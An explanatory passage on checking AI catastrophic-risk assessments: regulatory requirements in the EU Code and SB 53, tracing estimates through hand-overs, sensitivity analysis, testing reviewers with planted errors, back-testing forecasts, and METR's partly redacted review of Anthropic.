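Signatories to the Code define measurable risk tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to model capabilities and may also include risk estimates. Signatories must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples of what to consider include weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. When signatories report on a model, they must justify the margin and describe foreseeable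 conditions in which their conclusion would no longer hold.

The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". It lets companies choose the acceptable level of risk, the statistic to compare with it, and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The fraud developer could compare either its median or its 95th percentile with $40 million, if it justified the choice.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards, and how they use outside assessors. The law does not require a numerical risk model, an uncertainty interval or a safety margin.

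SB 53 defines severity more precisely than the EU Code. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The fraud example would not qualify even if annual losses reached $1.62 billion, because the total would come from many separate frauds. The law sets no minimum probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so two companies could both estimate a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such an incident and disagree about whether the definition covers it.

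## Checking an assessment and finding its weakest stage

A developer can publish its thresholds and follow them, as California requires, and still base a decision on a poor estimate. Because checking every input of a long assessment takes a long time, a reviewer can start with the number that determined the decision and trace it back to the test it came from.

### Following one number back

In the fraud example, that number is the $20 million. The reviewer works back from the decision to the test and compares what each team knew with what it passed on.

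| Hand-over | What the next people received | What they did not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to the public | "The model passed" | Which statistic the developer compared with $40 million |
| Risk modellers to the developer | $20 million | The range of $2.2 million to $180 million, the mean of $49 million, and the assumption that the four errors are independent |
| Experts to the risk modellers | A 2 percent chance of success | The range of 0.67 to 6 percent, and whether 2 percent is a median or a most likely value |
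| Evaluators to the experts | A position halfway between two benchmark tasks | The sampling error, and the tools and number of attempts the model had |

The reviewer then asks each team for the missing items. If nobody recorded an item, the next team must have guessed it or treated the number as exact.

METR did something similar with Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". Anthropic based this conclusion partly on a survey of staff about their use of the models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

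The wording of a conclusion can also lose information. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the acceleration in Anthropic's August report as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The reviewer should also note the age of each input. In SaferAI's nine cyber models, the results for the best available AI rest on benchmark scores from October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, up from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024. Because scores can rise this quickly, they soon go out of date. A reviewer can replace an old score without consulting the experts again, because they have already estimated the risk for several levels of ability, but this stops working once new models solve every task.

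The crime statistics are harder to replace. Murray and colleagues warn that data more than a year old may not describe the current situation, but they often had to use older data because so little was available. Ransom payments vary widely from year to year, and criminals change their methods. The Cl0p group, for example, used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly just steals them.

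### Choosing the next study

The reviewer can next rerun the calculation with wider inputs. Suppose nobody has studied the criminal forums, and the reviewer thinks the number of criminals is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, not 3. The other three factors stay at 3. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. For a product of independent lognormal factors, where *k* is a factor's spread,

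share of the variance = (ln *k*)² ÷ sum of (ln *k*)² over all factors

The number of criminals contributes 2.30², or 5.30, to the variance of the logarithm of the annual loss, and each of the other factors contributes 1.10², or 1.21. The total is 8.92, so the number of criminals accounts for about 59 percent of the variance. The annual loss is now uncertain by a factor of about 20, and its mean has risen from $49 million to $104 million.

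The table shows what different studies would achieve if the median loss stayed at $20 million.

| What the developer learns | Combined spread | 90 percent interval for annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 | $1.0 million to $397 million |
| The number of criminals, to within a factor of 3 | 9 | $2.2 million to $180 million |
| One of the other factors, exactly | 16 | $1.2 million to $322 million |
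| All three of the other factors, exactly | 10 | $2.0 million to $200 million |

A rough study of the criminals would therefore reduce the uncertainty slightly more than perfect knowledge of everything else.

A narrower range is useful to the developer only if it could change the decision. Suppose its rule is that the chance of exceeding $40 million must be below 10 percent. The chance is now about 35 percent, so the model fails. A study would probably move the median as well as narrow the range. The study of criminals would leave a spread of 9, so the model would pass if the median fell to $7.2 million, and the chance of that is about 20 percent. Learning one of the other factors exactly would leave a spread of 16, so the median would have to fall to $4.6 million, and the chance of that is about 1 percent. If the two studies cost the same, the developer should study the criminals. If it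 intends to add safeguards whatever the result, neither study is worth paying for to guide this decision.

This analysis depends on the ranges that the experts supplied. If they had overconfidently reported a factor of 3 for the number of criminals, each of the four factors would have had a 25 percent share, and the reviewer would have had no reason to single one out. It helps to widen the ranges together as well as one at a time, because errors in the factors may share a cause.

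Murray and colleagues suggest another way to choose a study, by finding the input where disagreement between experts most affects the result. They expect the first inputs found this way to be quantities, such as the number of attackers.

### What the cyber models showed

For the nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how much the whole distribution of the result changes, on average, when one input becomes known. Unlike a share of the variance in dollars, the index does not depend mainly on a few enormous losses. They found that the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the uncertainty in total risk to a similar degree. Studying one factor would therefore reduce that uncertainty only to a limited extent, as in the original fraud example, where learning one factor exactly reduces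 the spread only from 9 to 6.7.

The similarity may partly reflect how the modellers obtained the ranges. The simulated experts supplied the ranges for attacks with AI in eight of the nine scenarios, and may have produced similar ranges by default. The index also covers only the uncertainty included in a model, so it could not show the effect of weak elicitation.

An input can contribute a lot of uncertainty even if AI changes it little. To find which changes matter most, Murray and colleagues divided the change in expected loss among the four factors, in proportion to the logarithm of the change in each. If AI doubled the number of criminals in the fraud example and raised their chance of success by half, losses would triple, and the number of criminals would account for 63 percent of the increase. In the cyber models, the most important factor varied by scenario, but it was never the number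 of attempts per attacker when AI was at its late-2025 level or able to solve every benchmark task. A company would use this analysis to choose a defence and the index to decide what to measure next.

### Testing the reviewer

Reviewers make mistakes too. In a small test, SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to check 12 probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. The modellers had replaced three of them with false figures and rewritten the supporting reasons to match.

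| Step of the attack | Original most likely value | False value | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also "a little high" |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be a significant obstacle |

The expert objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues concluded that the review process worked as planned, at least for cybersecurity. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The modellers had warned the expert that some values might be false, so he had more reason to be suspicious than an ordinary reviewer would. Two of the objections were mild. He gave no figure of his own for administrator rights, and if he had 85 percent in mind, his figure was closer to the false value than to the original. The published log covers only the three false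 figures, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine ones he would also have rejected.

Three successes are also too few to estimate a success rate. A reviewer who catches only 37 percent of errors would catch all three about 5 percent of the time.

The example shows why a reviewer should check individual steps as well as the total. The two inflated figures would have more than doubled the attack's estimated chance of success, but the third error would have turned that increase into a 39 percent fall. A reviewer who looked only at the total would have seen a moderate change and missed three large errors.

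Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who review a finished model may be drawn towards its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately, then work towards a consensus, though this would cost more. A cheaper improvement would be to repeat the test with several reviewers, give them no warning, and count their false alarms. The modellers could also plant errors in the hand-overs, for example by relabelling a most likely value as a median.

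### Comparing forecasts with events

The best check on an estimate is to compare it with what happened, a comparison forecasters call back-testing. A reviewer can collect a team's old 90 percent intervals and count how many contained the true value. If only 12 out of 20 did, the team was almost certainly overconfident. If the forecasts were independent, 12 or fewer of a well-calibrated team's 20 intervals would contain the true value about once in 2,400 times.

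Reviewers had an early chance to make such a comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological weapons. Specialists and general forecasters expected AI to take until 2030 to reach certain abilities that might raise the risk, but it reached some of them within months of the survey. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test about five years earlier than forecast.

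For 2028, the median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists. Someone who wants a single figure has to combine these with the chance that AI will have the ability by then. If 0.3 percent is the risk without it,

annual risk = P(ability) × 1.5% + (1 − P(ability)) × 0.3%

An error in an early stage can make the final estimate badly wrong even if every later stage is right. A planner who gave the ability a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028 would have calculated an annual risk of 0.42 percent. Now that it has arrived, the same formula gives 1.5 percent, 3.6 times as high, although no one has changed their mind about how dangerous the ability is. Over five years, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 1.5 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and 7.3 percent if the annual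 risk is 1.5 percent.

The missed forecast is also a reason to doubt the 1.5 percent. Specialists who expected the ability in 2030 may have imagined it alongside the other abilities they expected AI to have by then. If it arrived without them, 1.5 percent could be too high. But people who underestimated how fast AI would improve at a virology test may also have underestimated how much it would help an attacker. A reviewer should therefore ask the specialists for new conditional estimates instead of just inserting the new date.

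Forecasters can make an assessment easier to check by saying beforehand how new evidence would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The participants predicted the result and recorded how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. A reviewer can then check whether the experts change their estimates as they said they would. Someone who would keep the same estimate whatever the trial found is relying on other evidence, and the reviewer can ask what it is.

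Back-testing works for test scores, laboratory trials and common crimes, but hardly at all for catastrophes, because they are so rare. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97 percent if the annual risk is 0.3 percent, and still 86 percent if the annual risk is 1.5 percent. A reviewer who first thought the two risk figures equally likely would, after ten years without an epidemic, still give the higher one a 47 percent chance of being right. By the rule of thumb for rare events, it would take about 200 years without an epidemic to show that the annual risk was below 1.5 percent, and AI would have to stay the same throughout. Jackson and colleagues list validating risk models and tracking their assumptions among the field's open questions.

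### When outsiders cannot see the evidence

Reviewers of a catastrophic risk must therefore judge the evidence and reasoning directly, and much of the evidence belongs to the developer. METR had unusually good access for its November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

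Readers of the published report see much less. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the key evidence, explaining that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since speeding up competitors could itself increase the risk. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An outsider can't check whether METR chose a sensible interpretation, or rerun the analysis with another.

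The evidence that METR could publish shows how much such choices matter. The speed-up of 1.9 in its main benchmark analysis fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can use such a table to judge how much the redactions matter. In the wider fraud example, uncertainty about the number of criminals accounts for 59 percent of the variance and uncertainty about the loss per success for 14 percent, so redacting the evidence for the number of criminals would matter more.

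Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to check. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish more evidence, not just endorse or reject what a company says. Scientists who do not profit from faster development could then form their own views, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. METR's own report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

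Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which could give regulators or approved reviewers access to material that the public can't see. A second team could then study the redacted evidence without seeing METR's conclusions, and the difference between the two teams' estimates would give readers some idea of how much the estimates depend on interpretation.
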